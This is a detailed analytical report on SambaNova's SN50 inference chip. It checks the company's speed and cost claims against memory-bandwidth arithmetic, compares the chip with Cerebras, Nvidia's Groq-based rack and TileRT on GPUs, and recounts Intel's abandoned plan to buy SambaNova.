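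A single rack could also do it with speculative decoding, but the draft model would also use bandwidth. Suppose a draft model with 8 billion parameters guesses five tokens before each pass of the main model. Each round would then read 40 GB for the draft model in addition to 70 GB for the main model. At an MBU of 80 percent, the rack could complete about 214 rounds per second, and each round would have to yield an average of 4.2 tokens out of a possible six. That success rate is high, but not impossible for predictable text such as code. A draft model with 1 billion parameters would need to yield only 2.9 tokens per round, but smaller models guess less accurately.

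The 895 figure is therefore physically possible, but its meaning depends a lot on how SambaNova reached it. If SambaNova used 64 chips, it is comparing four racks with what was probably a single GPU server. If it used speculative decoding and the B200 did not, part of the fivefold advantage comes from a technique that GPUs can also use. Nvidia reports that speculative decoding tripled the B200's throughput on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

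By the same arithmetic, the B200 server reads about 13 TB/s at 184 tokens per second. If it has eight GPUs, that is a fifth of its 64 TB/s bandwidth, much like the H100 server that ran the smaller Llama model. (The Next Platform took the Nvidia machine to be a GB200 NVL72 with 72 GPUs, which would make the share far lower. But SambaNova's footnote specifies the B200, and SemiAnalysis lists the two as separate products.) At full utilization, eight B200s could generate about 910 tokens per second, slightly more than the SN50's claimed maximum. SambaNova's advantage in this comparison comes from GPUs leaving most of their bandwidth unused at high speeds. That advantage would shrink if better software fixed the problem, and Shan and colleagues showed in August that software can fix a good part of it.

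### How a throughput figure became a cost figure

The footnote for the cost claim compares throughput per chip, again on Llama 3.3 70B. An SN50 produces about as much as a B200 when each user gets 33 tokens per second, and about 25 times as much when each user gets 184. SambaNova gets its factor of three by averaging the throughput advantage over Llama 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek 671B, "assuming a latency budget".

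A latency budget limits how long a user may have to wait, so it in effect sets a minimum speed. SambaNova doesn't state the limit it used, although the result depends almost entirely on it. The average would be close to one if the minimum speed were low, but could be ten or more if it were high.

The ratio rises so steeply because a GPU's throughput collapses as it approaches its top speed. SemiAnalysis has measured this for the B200 on the same model at FP8, with longer prompts of 8,000 tokens:

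| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per B200 | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5,994 | $0.08 |
| 76 | 3,981 | $0.12 |
| 108 | 2,352 | $0.20 |

(These totals include the tokens of the prompts.)

The 25-fold advantage is at 184 tokens per second, the B200's top speed in this test, where it can serve only a few users at once. The B200 can't reach 185, so the ratio there would be infinite. The large ratio at 184 therefore mostly reflects where the B200's range ends.

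Still, the throughput that the ratio implies for the SN50 is believable. If the B200 result came from eight GPUs with a single user, each GPU would generate 23 tokens per second, and an SN50 would have to generate 575. A 16-chip rack would then need to serve 50 users at 184 tokens per second each, which takes an MBU of about 52 percent. If the GPUs had four users instead of one, the rack would need to serve 200 users at an MBU of about 75 percent. That would be demanding, but eight SN40s have reached a higher MBU on a model of this size.

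At the other end of the range, even the "1X" is a strong claim, because the B200 has more than four times the SN50's memory bandwidth and would be hard to match with large batches. But matching it would benefit a buyer only if the SN50 were also cheaper. Many services run at about this speed. Patel and colleagues looked at the companies offering DeepSeek-R1 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that a typical one delivered around 35 tokens per second to each user. If DeepSeek-R1 behaves like Llama, the SN50 has almost no throughput advantage at that speed, by SambaNova's own figures. The company is betting that agents will make customers want much higher speeds and pay for them. In its launch post, SambaNova points to the fast mode that Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 2.5 times as fast and cost six times as much.

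The cost per token also depends on the hourly cost of each chip. An SN50 with three times the throughput of a B200 makes tokens at a third of the cost only if the two chips cost the same per hour. If the SN50 cost half as much per hour, its tokens would cost a sixth as much as the B200's, and if it cost twice as much, they would cost two-thirds as much. SambaNova's spokesperson gave CRN a different basis for the claim, "system-level modeling across representative production deployments", which included hardware, power, cooling, networking and sustained utilization. Such a model is the right way to estimate the total cost of ownership, but SambaNova hasn't published it, and it would be a coincidence if it gave the same factor of three as an average of throughput ratios. The company may have assumed equal costs per chip.

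Without a price for the SN50, outsiders can't settle this, but they can use the B200's figures to estimate what the price would have to be. At 5,994 tokens per second and $0.08 per million tokens, a B200 costs its owner about $1.70 per hour, or about $60,000 over four years of continuous use. SemiAnalysis calculates this cost for very large cloud companies that own their hardware, and it includes the GPU's share of all running costs. For a threefold throughput advantage to become a threefold cost advantage, a rack of 16 SN50s would have to cost no more than about $950,000 over four years, including electricity and space in the data center.

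SambaNova has also made larger and broader claims. In the launch post, it promises "8x the savings" over B200s for models like gpt-oss, with no footnote giving the speed or prices behind the figure. Gpt-oss is a risky model for such a claim because GPUs' performance on it has improved quickly. Nvidia says software updates cut the cost of running gpt-oss-120b at 100 tokens per second from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens within two months. On its website, SambaNova now claims "3X the savings compared to competitive chip hardware", whereas in the press release it limited the claim to GPUs.

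### The July tests on MiniMax M2.7

The first results for the SN50 from outside testers came in July 2026, when SambaNova showed its system with four H200s and 16 SN50s at the RAISE Summit. *Intel-backed AI chip startup SambaNova breathes new life into aging Nvidia GPUs* (Mann, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 763 tokens per second with a 10,000-token prompt on MiniMax M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 230 billion parameters. Three weeks later, SambaNova published results from SemiAnalysis for two ways of dividing the rack.

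| Tester | How the 16 SN50s worked | Prompt | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | One rack, with four H200s for prefill | 10,000 tokens | 763 |
| Artificial Analysis | The same | "Short-context" | up to 850 |
| Artificial Analysis | The same | "Long-context" | over 450 |
| SemiAnalysis | All 16 on each token | Not stated | about 800 |
| SemiAnalysis | Two groups of eight | Not stated | about 400 |

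SambaNova usually advertises the speed of 850 tokens per second, but the 763 figure is the most useful because it is the only one with an exact prompt length. SambaNova credits Artificial Analysis with the long-context figure of 450 too, but Mann attributes it to SambaNova. Going from 850 to 450 tokens per second raises the time per token from 1.2 to 2.2 milliseconds, which makes sense if the chips have to read a much larger KV cache. The slowdown is hard to judge without an exact prompt length, since it would be impressive at 150,000 tokens of text but disappointing at 30,000.

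Two testers got similar top speeds on real hardware, three weeks apart. Their results are much better evidence than the launch figures, and leave little doubt that an SN50 rack can run a mid-sized modern model at around 800 tokens per second for one user. GPUs with ordinary software are far slower. SemiAnalysis compares the B200 with AMD's MI355X on the same model at speeds of up to 110 tokens per second, with prompts of 8,000 tokens. The SN50's 763 tokens per second is about seven times the top of that range, a larger multiple than SambaNova claimed at launch.

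The July results don't confirm the 895 tokens per second claimed for Llama, because MiniMax M2.7 is much easier to run fast. It uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, so at one byte per parameter the rack reads about 10 GB per pass, compared with 70 GB for Llama. At 763 tokens per second, the rack reads about 8 TB/s, an eighth of what the Llama figure requires.

It is also only about a quarter of the rack's bandwidth. In theory, the rack could run this model at 2,900 tokens per second for one user, even without speculative decoding, so it spends most of each step on something other than reading weights. The likely causes are exchanges between chips and other fixed delays, the same kind of overhead that SambaNova criticizes in GPUs. Dataflow has reduced this overhead but not eliminated it. Larger batches and larger models should use the bandwidth better, and SambaNova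 assumes this in its projections for DeepSeek-R1.

Mann writes that the system was several times faster than competing providers that use only GPUs. This is true of the speed a user sees, but those providers run public services, where each machine answers many customers at once. SambaNova showed a preview system and hasn't said how many requests it was handling during the test. If it was handling only one, a fairer comparison would be with a GPU server that was also handling only one.

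### What the second SemiAnalysis result means

When SambaNova split the rack into two groups of eight, each user got half the speed. If each group had served only one user, the rack would have produced 800 tokens per second in total either way, and there would have been no reason to split it. Each group must therefore have served several users in the SemiAnalysis test, but SambaNova doesn't say how many.

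In the text of its post, SambaNova describes the throughput at this point as "starting to approach the fastest throughput of B200s". That could mean a B200's highest throughput at any speed, or its throughput when it serves each user as fast as it can. The two are very different, and the first meaning is unlikely. Eight SN50s have 14.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so at 400 passes per second they can read at most 37 GB per pass. If requests choose their experts evenly and independently, that is enough for four or five users, and each chip generates at most 250 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis measured 10,432 tokens per second per B200 at 37 tokens per second for each user. One in nine of those was an output token, which makes about 1,160 output tokens per second. The SN50s could come close to this only if speculative decoding gave them several tokens per pass.

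SemiAnalysis' way of counting chips also helps the SN50. When different chips do prefill and decode, InferenceX divides the output by the number of decode chips alone. SemiAnalysis warns in *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7*, a page of results for this model, that such figures are not an "apples-to-apples comparison" with systems that do both on the same chips. For the July system, this method would count the 16 SN50s and leave out the four H200s. Counting all 20 chips would lower the output per chip by 20 percent. A B200 that handles both phases also spends part of its time processing prompts, which the SN50s in the July system don't do.

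SambaNova writes that the benchmark measured decode on the SN50. It doesn't say whether H200s handled the prompts in the SemiAnalysis test, as they did at the summit.

### No official InferenceX result yet

Almost all public information about these tests comes from SambaNova or from press reports on its announcements. On its page about the company, *SambaNova*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed four models in autumn 2026, some in several versions, but not MiniMax M2.7. The page covers SambaNova's public cloud service and doesn't identify the chips it runs on. It also lists the prices SambaNova charges, such as $0.20 per million tokens for the newer MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, averaged over cached, new and generated tokens. These prices may be higher or lower than the cost of producing the tokens.

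SemiAnalysis ran its test, but the result is not an official InferenceX entry. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the procedure for official entries. The exact software, commands and division of the model among chips go into a public repository. An automated system then runs the test on the real hardware while anyone can read the log. Every point in the published charts links to the run that produced it, and an outsider with the same hardware could repeat the test. The SN50 figures have no such public recipe or log, so nobody outside the companies can look up the prompt length, the number of users or the use of speculative decoding.

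At the end of July, SambaNova said it looked forward to entering the SN50 in the official benchmark. That autumn, the list of tested chips included products from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI but none from SambaNova, which appeared only among the benchmark's supporters. The SN50 is also missing from the chip pages and articles listed in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, an index of the site. The benchmark is open to more than GPUs, since it includes Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed for itself. The SN50's absence may be innocent, because a new product takes time to prepare and SambaNova has few racks to spare. But an official entry would answer most of the open questions about the July tests.

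### Would agents notice the difference?

SambaNova sells the SN50 as a chip for agents, but its launch comparison used prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each, which resembles a short chat. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) call fixed-length tests "an inaccurate way to measure workloads" now that agents dominate the traffic. In their recorded coding sessions, run on DeepSeek V4, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. One request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input.

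Such short answers reduce the value of fast decode. Suppose two systems both take one second to produce the first token of a 413-token answer. The user has the whole answer after about 1.5 seconds at 895 tokens per second, and after about 3.2 seconds at 184 tokens per second. The SN50's advantage falls from 4.9 times to 2.2 times. It would be about three times for a 1,000-token answer and would approach 4.9 times for long chains of reasoning. SemiAnalysis now reports a measure that includes the wait for the first token, but SambaNova has published only decode speeds for the July system. That system may well produce its first token later than an all-GPU system would, because the KV cache must move from the H200s to the SN50s.

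The newer benchmark would also test features that SambaNova promotes but hasn't had outsiders measure. It keeps a set number of agent sessions running for at least 15 minutes, with pauses while agents use tools and bursts when one agent starts several others. A system does well only if it can store many KV caches and retrieve each one in time. If SambaNova's DDR memory is as useful for this as the company says, the benefit should be clear in the results.

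### Cost per token depends on the number of users

The July results don't give enough information to calculate what a token costs on the SN50. That would require the price of the rack, the cost of the prefill GPUs and the number of users the system serves at a given speed. A rough example shows how much the number of users matters. If an SN50 costs $1.70 per hour, the same as a B200, and an H200 costs about $1.20, the July system would cost about $32 per hour. Both GPU costs are derived in the same way from SemiAnalysis's figures.

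| Load on 16 SN50s and four H200s | Output per hour | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user at 800 tokens per second | 2.9 million tokens | $11 |
| Ten users at 400 tokens per second | 14.4 million tokens | $2.20 |

Ten users is about the most that the bandwidth allows at that speed without speculative decoding. A B200 at 37 tokens per second for each user costs about $0.45 per million output tokens, including the cost of processing prompts. So even under favorable assumptions, fast tokens from this system would cost several times as much as slow ones from GPUs. Some customers will pay for the higher speed, which GPUs can't offer with ordinary software. But the threefold saving, though promised generally, applies only to customers who would otherwise push GPUs to speeds at which they are very inefficient.

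In *SambaNova could cap AI CapEx*, Peddie is careful to say that businesses could lower their inference costs if production systems match the test results. However, he also writes that the tests showed "substantially higher inference throughput" than GPU-only systems. The published figures don't show that, because they are speeds for individual users.

Test results are also lacking for larger models. MiniMax M2.7 fits on four SN50s at one byte per parameter, so a rack has plenty of room for it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would fit in one rack only at about half a byte per parameter. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need at least two racks even at that precision. For models of this size, the chips have to communicate through the switches between nodes, and SambaNova's published speeds for 64 or more SN50s are projections. The promised demonstrations with up to 128 chips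 would be the first real test of whether the design works at the scale SambaNova built it for.

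## Other ways to generate tokens fast

The SN50's closest rivals on speed are other specialized systems, whose decode speed is also limited by memory bandwidth. Cerebras and Nvidia's new Groq-based rack raise that limit by keeping a model's weights in SRAM. The SN50 keeps them in HBM, as GPUs do, but is designed to waste less of the bandwidth. TileRT is software designed to do the same on ordinary GPUs.

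| System | Memory that holds the weights | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Cerebras CS-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s |
| One Groq 3 LPX rack (256 chips) | SRAM | 128 GB | 40,000 TB/s |
| One SN50 rack (16 chips) | HBM | 1,024 GB | about 29 TB/s |
| One server with eight B200s | HBM | 1,440 GB | 64 TB/s |

By these numbers, the SN50 is in the same class as GPUs, so better GPU software is a more direct threat to SambaNova than to Cerebras or Groq.

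### Cerebras: one model on 20 wafers

Cerebras makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into many separate chips. Shan and colleagues say its current system, the CS-3, has about 900,000 cores. Such a chip can read a model's weights in almost no time, but fitting them on the chip is difficult.

In May 2026, Cerebras announced that it was running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second, on a prompt that Cerebras said was 10,000 tokens long. According to VentureBeat (2026), this was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest GPU cloud. A complete response, including reasoning and a 500-token answer, took 5.6 seconds, compared with 163.7 seconds on Moonshot's own service.

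At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 500 GB. They would fit on 12 wafers, but Cerebras uses about 20. The layers are spread across the wafers, and each token passes from one wafer to the next. All the experts of a layer share a wafer, so a token reaches its experts over the wafer's internal connections, whereas SN50s have to send it over Ethernet. While one wafer processes one user's token, the other wafers process tokens for other users.

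Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, or 16 GB. At 981 tokens per second, reading them takes 16 TB/s, less than a thousandth of a single wafer's bandwidth. Something other than memory must limit the speed, most likely moving data between wafers and the many steps that have to wait for each other. Model Bandwidth Utilization is therefore of very little use for this kind of machine, although it is important for GPUs and the SN50.

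This speed takes a lot of space. Twenty CS-3s have 880 GB of SRAM in total, less than the HBM in one SN50 rack. That rack could also hold Kimi K2.6, and its bandwidth would limit it to about 1,800 tokens per second for one user. If it used only a quarter of its bandwidth, as it did with MiniMax M2.7, it would reach a little under 500. By this rough estimate, one air-cooled rack would reach half of Cerebras' speed, which would be a respectable result.

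Lack of room also limits what Cerebras can sell. It offers Kimi K2.6 only to large companies, which were still trialing it, and Wang said Cerebras can't run six other models at the same time. For models with public prices, he puts Cerebras's rates in the middle to upper part of the range for GPU services.

### Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack uses technology from Groq, a maker of SRAM-based inference chips that struck a deal with Nvidia in December 2025. Each of the rack's 256 chips has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, according to Nvidia. The rack also has 12 TB of DDR5 and needs liquid cooling.

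When so many chips exchange small results, setting up each transfer takes most of the time: choosing a link, preparing the sender and receiver, and resolving conflicts when two chips need the same link. Nvidia's compiler schedules all of this in advance, down to the clock cycle. A chip sends each 320-byte piece of a result as soon as that piece is ready, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle it arrives. SambaNova's compiler also plans routes in advance, but the company's chips communicate over Ethernet.

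Nvidia reports that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token prompt and 3,382 with a 10,000-token prompt, so the longer prompt caused no slowdown. Gemma 4 31B is a dense Google model, which uses all 31 billion parameters for every token. Sixteen SN50s could run it at no more than 950 tokens per second at one byte per parameter without speculative decoding. SambaNova would need at least 58 chips at full bandwidth to match Nvidia's result that way.

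StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* cautions that Nvidia ran the test on a private, pre-release system, while the competing figures came from live services.

Gemma is also small enough to fit in one rack's SRAM. Kimi K2.6 would take four racks, and a model with 2 trillion parameters would take eight, even at half a byte per parameter. For large models, Nvidia plans to pair the LPX with its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. It describes three ways to share the work:

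- The GPUs do prefill and the LPX does all of decode, much like the Intel and SambaNova design.
- The GPUs compute attention during decode, while the LPX runs the feed-forward layers.
- The LPX runs a small draft model, and the GPUs check its guesses with the large one.

Decode is split according to the memory each step needs. Attention needs the large KV cache, so it suits chips with plenty of HBM. The feed-forward layers need only the current token and fixed weights, as *Nvidia Inference* (2026) explains. But the split means data has to cross between the racks repeatedly for every token, whereas the SN50 receives the KV cache once and finishes the answer alone. A mixture-of-experts model has most of its weights in the feed-forward layers, so this arrangement still needs a lot of SRAM. Nvidia's speeds for a 2-trillion-parameter model are projections.

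On 24 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that the LPX was in full production and that Nebius, a cloud company, would be the first to adopt it. Nebius was to receive racks later in the year, according to a CNBC report relayed in Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year*. The system that Artificial Analysis tested was in Nvidia's own data center. It is unclear whether any customer had a working rack by early December.

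### TileRT: dataflow on ordinary GPUs

TileRT removes the gaps between kernels by running the whole decode phase as one program. Its compiler prepares this program before the model runs. The host processor starts the program once, and it keeps running on the GPUs as it generates tokens.

Within the program, groups of threads have fixed jobs. Some fetch the next tiles of weights while others do arithmetic or exchange results with the other GPUs. Intermediate results stay in on-chip memory where possible. TileRT can also give entire GPUs different jobs. In the attention layers of GLM-5.1, for example, one GPU selects which earlier tokens to use, and the other seven compute the attention.

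This is close to what SambaNova's compiler does on the SN50, and the results are good. In August 2026, Shan and colleagues published tests of GLM-5 on a single server with eight B200s, for one user at a time:

| Prompt | TileRT, FP8 | Best ordinary software, FP8 | Best ordinary software, four-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 494 | 136 | 256 |
| About 8,000 tokens | 340 | 114 | 181 |

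(All figures are tokens per second for each user. Some of the ordinary results come from newer GPUs.)

TileRT was faster than even systems that read half as many bytes per token, and it still has room to improve. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5 reads about 42 GB per token, so generating 494 tokens per second without speculative decoding would take about a third of the server's bandwidth. TileRT supports speculative decoding, and if the test used it, each pass yielded several tokens, so the hardware made far fewer passes.

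The drawback is low total output. TileRT served one request per server in this test, and vLLM (2026) lists the same limit for TileRT 0.1.5, released in July. With the longer prompts, each GPU handled 160 tokens per second, including prompt tokens. Ordinary software on a B200 handles 1,527 tokens per second while giving each user 100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* (2026). At that page's rate of $1.73 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost about $3.00 with TileRT and $0.31 with the ordinary software.

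TileRT looks much better when compared with GPUs that also run at high speed. Shan and colleagues found that it could be up to 1.9 times as fast for each user at the same cost per output token.

Z.ai already sells a fast version of GLM-5.1 that uses TileRT, and Xiaomi sells a version of its MiMo model that does too. In June, TileRT reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for Xiaomi's trillion-parameter model on a single eight-GPU server. Xiaomi adapted the model and the software to each other, so other trillion-parameter models won't necessarily run as fast.

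### Can GPUs simply change jobs?

Shan and colleagues see flexibility as TileRT's main advantage over dedicated chips. The same GPU can do prefill, ordinary decode or fast decode, and an operator can switch it between these jobs hour by hour. vLLM makes this fairly easy because one group of prefill servers can feed both kinds of decode. A router marks the urgent requests for TileRT and leaves the others unmarked.

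An operator who buys dedicated decode chips, by contrast, fixes the share of fast capacity when it places the order. Changing that share takes months of moving racks and cables. Buying too much leaves expensive machines idle, and buying too little means turning away the customers who would have paid the most. Demand for fast tokens is hard to predict, and even a correct guess can soon be out of date. Shan and colleagues conclude that most buyers need a "speed tier" made from GPUs they would own anyway, rather than a "speed machine".

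This is a serious problem for SambaNova, but the cost comparison depends on how many users each machine can serve. With TileRT, 50 simultaneous fast requests require 50 servers, or 400 B200s. Suppose a dedicated rack costs as much per hour as one of those servers and handles five such requests at once. It could then be idle 80 percent of the time before TileRT became cheaper. TileRT is attractive when fast requests are rare or unpredictable, and dedicated chips are attractive when there is a steady stream of them. SemiAnalysis plans to test TileRT with batches of two, four and eight, which could change this calculation considerably.

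TileRT also supports very few models. The July version runs GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and by August SemiAnalysis had dropped GLM-5.1 from its main benchmark as outdated. When GLM-5.2 came out, TileRT didn't support it. *Running GLM-5.2 5× faster than vLLM* (abhishek.it, 2026) describes getting it to run on TileRT anyway, at about 480 tokens per second, after hitting three obstacles, one of them permanent. An operator can't move GPUs to fast decode for a model that TileRT doesn't run. SambaNova also has to adapt its compiler to new architectures, but it has worked on that compiler for nine years and applied it to a wider range of models.

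Shan and colleagues acknowledge that TileRT's developers must work around the GPU's own schedulers and caches, which were designed for many separate programs. They add that software can bring a GPU closer to its HBM limit but can't raise the limit, so they expect SRAM machines to keep the top of the market. This advantage applies more to Cerebras and Groq than to SambaNova, because the SN50 also has an HBM limit.

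SambaNova's best answer may be that buyers can add an SN50 rack to GPUs they already own, as in the July demonstration with four H200s. But the rack still adds a fixed amount of fast capacity that someone has to keep busy. It is less risky than a rack that can only do fast decode, since SN50s can also run prefill and serve larger batches. By SambaNova's own figures, an SN50 matches a B200's throughput on Llama 3.3 70B at low speeds. If outside tests confirmed that, idle SN50s could take over ordinary traffic, and much of the concern about keeping the rack busy would disappear.

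### General Compute's rebuttal

The most detailed reply, General Compute's *Why TileRT Cannot Catch SambaNova SN50*, argues that software can't turn a GPU into a dataflow chip. General Compute has a stake in the outcome. Its inference cloud uses SambaNova chips for decode and AMD GPUs for prefill, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference cloud operator General Compute raises $400M in debt financing* (2026). Sacra says the $400M debt is for buying accelerators and building infrastructure. The reply ends with an advertisement for General Compute's service, which the company says runs on "custom ASIC infrastructure".

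Some of the technical claims in General Compute's post are wrong. The company writes that TileRT still launches kernels repeatedly, with each launch taking 5 to 20 microseconds. But SemiAnalysis reports that the host launches the program once, and General Compute itself writes elsewhere in the post that TileRT combines decode into a single persistent kernel.

It also says that the SN50 keeps the KV cache in the memory units next to its compute units. But at 140,000 tokens, the cache of Llama 3.3 70B takes up 23 GB at one byte per number, and 16 SN50s together have only 7 GB of SRAM. According to SambaNova's datasheet, the chip keeps KV caches in HBM. A 70-billion-parameter model is also too large for the SRAM, so the short distances inside the chip can't much reduce the time needed to read it. At two bytes per parameter, reading the model takes 42 milliseconds at an H100's bandwidth and 76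 at an SN50's.

General Compute's point about scale is stronger. It says that no GPU system in public benchmarks splits each calculation across more than eight GPUs for fast decode, even when 72 are available. SambaNova has shown 16 SN50s working on each token and designed the chip for groups of up to 256. But SambaNova has to scale further to match its rivals, because it takes 35 SN50s to equal the memory bandwidth of eight B200s.

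The post also predicts that the SN50 will have two to three times lower latency than TileRT, about ten times the throughput and a tenth of the cost per token. It doesn't specify a model, prompt length or number of users for these predictions. A large throughput advantage over software that serves one user at a time is easy to believe, but it is little evidence of an advantage over GPUs running larger batches.

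General Compute partly agrees with SemiAnalysis about flexibility. It calls the ability to reassign GPUs TileRT's "real value", though at a much higher cost per token, and argues that dataflow chips can also move from very fast decode to medium speeds. That argument is reasonable, but it covers only a move to slower speeds. If demand for fast tokens exceeds what an operator's SN50s can supply, the operator has to buy more SN50s or use something like TileRT.

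### Why these speeds don't make a ranking

It is tempting to put the published speeds in order, but each belongs to a different model:

| System | Model | Weights read per token | Prompt | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 31 GB at one byte per parameter | 100,000 tokens | 3,431 |
| About 20 Cerebras CS-3s | Kimi K2.6 | 16 GB | 10,000 tokens | 981 |
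| 16 SN50s and four H200s | MiniMax M2.7 | 10 GB at one byte per parameter | 10,000 tokens | 763 |
| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5 | 42 GB | about 8,000 tokens | 340 |

The SN50 generated tokens more than twice as fast as TileRT, but it ran MiniMax M2.7, while TileRT ran GLM-5, which reads about four times as much data per token. Multiplying speed by data read per token gives 14 TB/s for TileRT and 8 TB/s for the SN50 rack. This comparison is also unfair, because fixed delays don't shrink with the model, which makes it harder to use the bandwidth well with a small model.

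Measured speed depends on the prompts too. On the same LPX system and model, Nvidia measured a median of 4,767 tokens per second for coding questions, 39 percent more than Artificial Analysis found with its own prompts. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so Artificial Analysis counts every model's output with the same tokenizer.

Ordinary GPU services keep getting faster. When GLM-5.2 came out, the inference provider Baseten offered it on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at just over 280 tokens per second, according to its *How we built the world’s fastest API for GLM-5.2*. A month later, Baseten reported 601 tokens per second in *How we built the new fastest API for GLM-5.2*.

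A fair comparison would use one model at one precision, with the same prompts and answer length. It would either exclude speculative decoding or allow it on every system and report the number of tokens per pass. It would include the wait for the first token and count every chip, including those used for prefill. It would also report speed at several numbers of users for a given cost per hour, since the fastest system for one user may be a poor choice for 20.

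GLM-5 would be a good first comparison, because TileRT's results are public and the model fits in one SN50 rack at FP8. Ignoring the KV cache and speculative decoding, the rack's bandwidth limits it to about 700 tokens per second for one user. On the same assumptions, the rack's 16 SN50s would need an MBU of about 49 percent to match TileRT's 340 tokens per second. Matching 494 tokens per second would take about 70 percent, well above what SambaNova projects for DeepSeek-R1 on larger groups of chips.

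## How a planned purchase became a minority investment

In December 2025, Intel was close to buying all of SambaNova for about $1.6 billion. By the time the two companies announced their collaboration in February, the purchase had been called off and Intel had invested $35 million in SambaNova's funding round. Almost all public details of the talks come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The figures for Intel's stake are more reliable because they come from a filing with the US securities regulator.

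### SambaNova runs short of money

SambaNova's valuation peaked in April 2021, when the Japanese technology group SoftBank led a $676 million round that valued the company at about $5 billion ($5.1 billion, according to The Next Platform). The generative AI boom that began the following year mostly benefited Nvidia. Customers preferred Nvidia's chips because they handle many kinds of AI work, while SambaNova's are more specialized, according to three people quoted in Reuters' *Intel pursued deals that boosted CEO Lip-Bu Tan's fortune, sources say*. Three people also said that SambaNova was about to run out of cash.

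In April 2025, the company laid off 77 people in California, reportedly about 15 percent of its staff. It also shifted from chips for training to selling inference as a service, according to xpu.pub's *SambaNova Retreats from Training, Bets on Inference Services* (2025). The article noted that SambaNova had never published results from MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark, and questioned the chips' effectiveness for that reason.

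Reuters reported that SambaNova tried to raise money but found few willing investors. Its revenue was too low to support its previous valuation, and bankers thought the company was worth between $2 billion and about $3 billion.

Some existing investors helped fund SambaNova through the autumn. Intel Capital invested $10 million in October 2025, according to Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). Funds affiliated with Lip-Bu Tan, who is both Intel's chief executive and SambaNova's chairman, invested another $10 million. Both investments were simple agreements for future equity (SAFEs). A SAFE can get money quickly to a company whose value is in doubt, because the investor pays at once but receives shares only at the next funding round, when new investors set a price.

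SambaNova describes 2025 differently. It told Dastin and Cherney of Reuters that the year was its strongest yet, and it claimed record bookings and revenue in its February announcement, but it gave no figures in either case. Both accounts can be true, since a company can have record sales and still spend more than it earns.

### From first talks to a term sheet

In the summer of 2025, Tan asked Intel to look at a deal, according to three of Reuters' sources. Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Be in Talks to Buy Chip Startup SambaNova* (2025) made the talks public on 30 October. The talks were then preliminary, and SambaNova was working with bankers to gauge interest from other buyers. Bloomberg's sources expected a price below SambaNova's 2021 valuation of $5 billion.

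On 10 December, Reuters reported, citing one person, that the two companies had signed a non-binding term sheet. WIRED also reported a term sheet but gave no price. On 12 December, Bloomberg's *Intel Is Said to Near $1.6 Billion Deal for Chip Firm SambaNova* (2025) put the price at about $1.6 billion including debt, with a deal possible as soon as January. heise online's *Intel's acquisition of SambaNova for 1.6 billion likely close to completion* notes that WIRED and Bloomberg relied on their own unnamed sources and didn't cite each other. The term sheet is therefore fairly well supported, but the price comes mainly from Bloomberg's sources.

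Because the $1.6 billion included debt, part of it would have covered what SambaNova owed, and shareholders would have received only the rest. The amount of debt isn't public. Even the full sum was less than a third of the 2021 valuation and only about 40 percent more than the $1.13 billion that investors had put in before the February round (The Next Platform's total of $1.48 billion minus that round). Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before holders of ordinary shares receive anything, so employees with ordinary shares might have been left with little.

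heise online attributes the low price to the ties between the two companies, since Intel and SoftBank both already owned part of SambaNova. That isn't very convincing, because the other shareholders had no reason to give Intel a discount. A shortage of cash and a lack of other buyers explain the price better.

A term sheet is a short document that sets out the main points of a deal, such as the price, the form of payment and the conditions each side has to meet. Lawyers use it to draft the purchase contract while the buyer examines the other company's accounts, customer contracts and technology. Because this one was non-binding, either Intel or SambaNova could ask for a different price or withdraw without owing compensation.

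Term sheets often include a few binding clauses, usually confidentiality and a period during which the seller may not negotiate with anyone else. Neither company has published their term sheet, so it isn't clear whether Intel had any such protection. Bloomberg reported on 12 December that SambaNova had also signed term sheets with possible financial investors and might still choose another path. Either Intel had no exclusive right to negotiate, or SambaNova had signed with the others first.

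### Why the talks failed

After takeover talks with Intel stalled, SambaNova instead wanted to raise $300 million to $500 million from technology companies, chip makers and other investors, according to Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026), published on 21 January. Intel was considering whether to invest as well. When CRN asked about the purchase in February, SambaNova's spokesperson said it was "not in discussion at this stage", which leaves room for a later attempt. Intel declined to comment.

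The Next Platform blames price for the failure of the planned purchase. After Nvidia struck its roughly $20 billion deal with Groq in late December, SambaNova's owners were unlikely to accept the $1.6 billion that Intel was reportedly willing to pay. The Next Platform also suggests, without offering evidence, that Nvidia paid so much partly to make SambaNova and Cerebras too expensive for anyone else.

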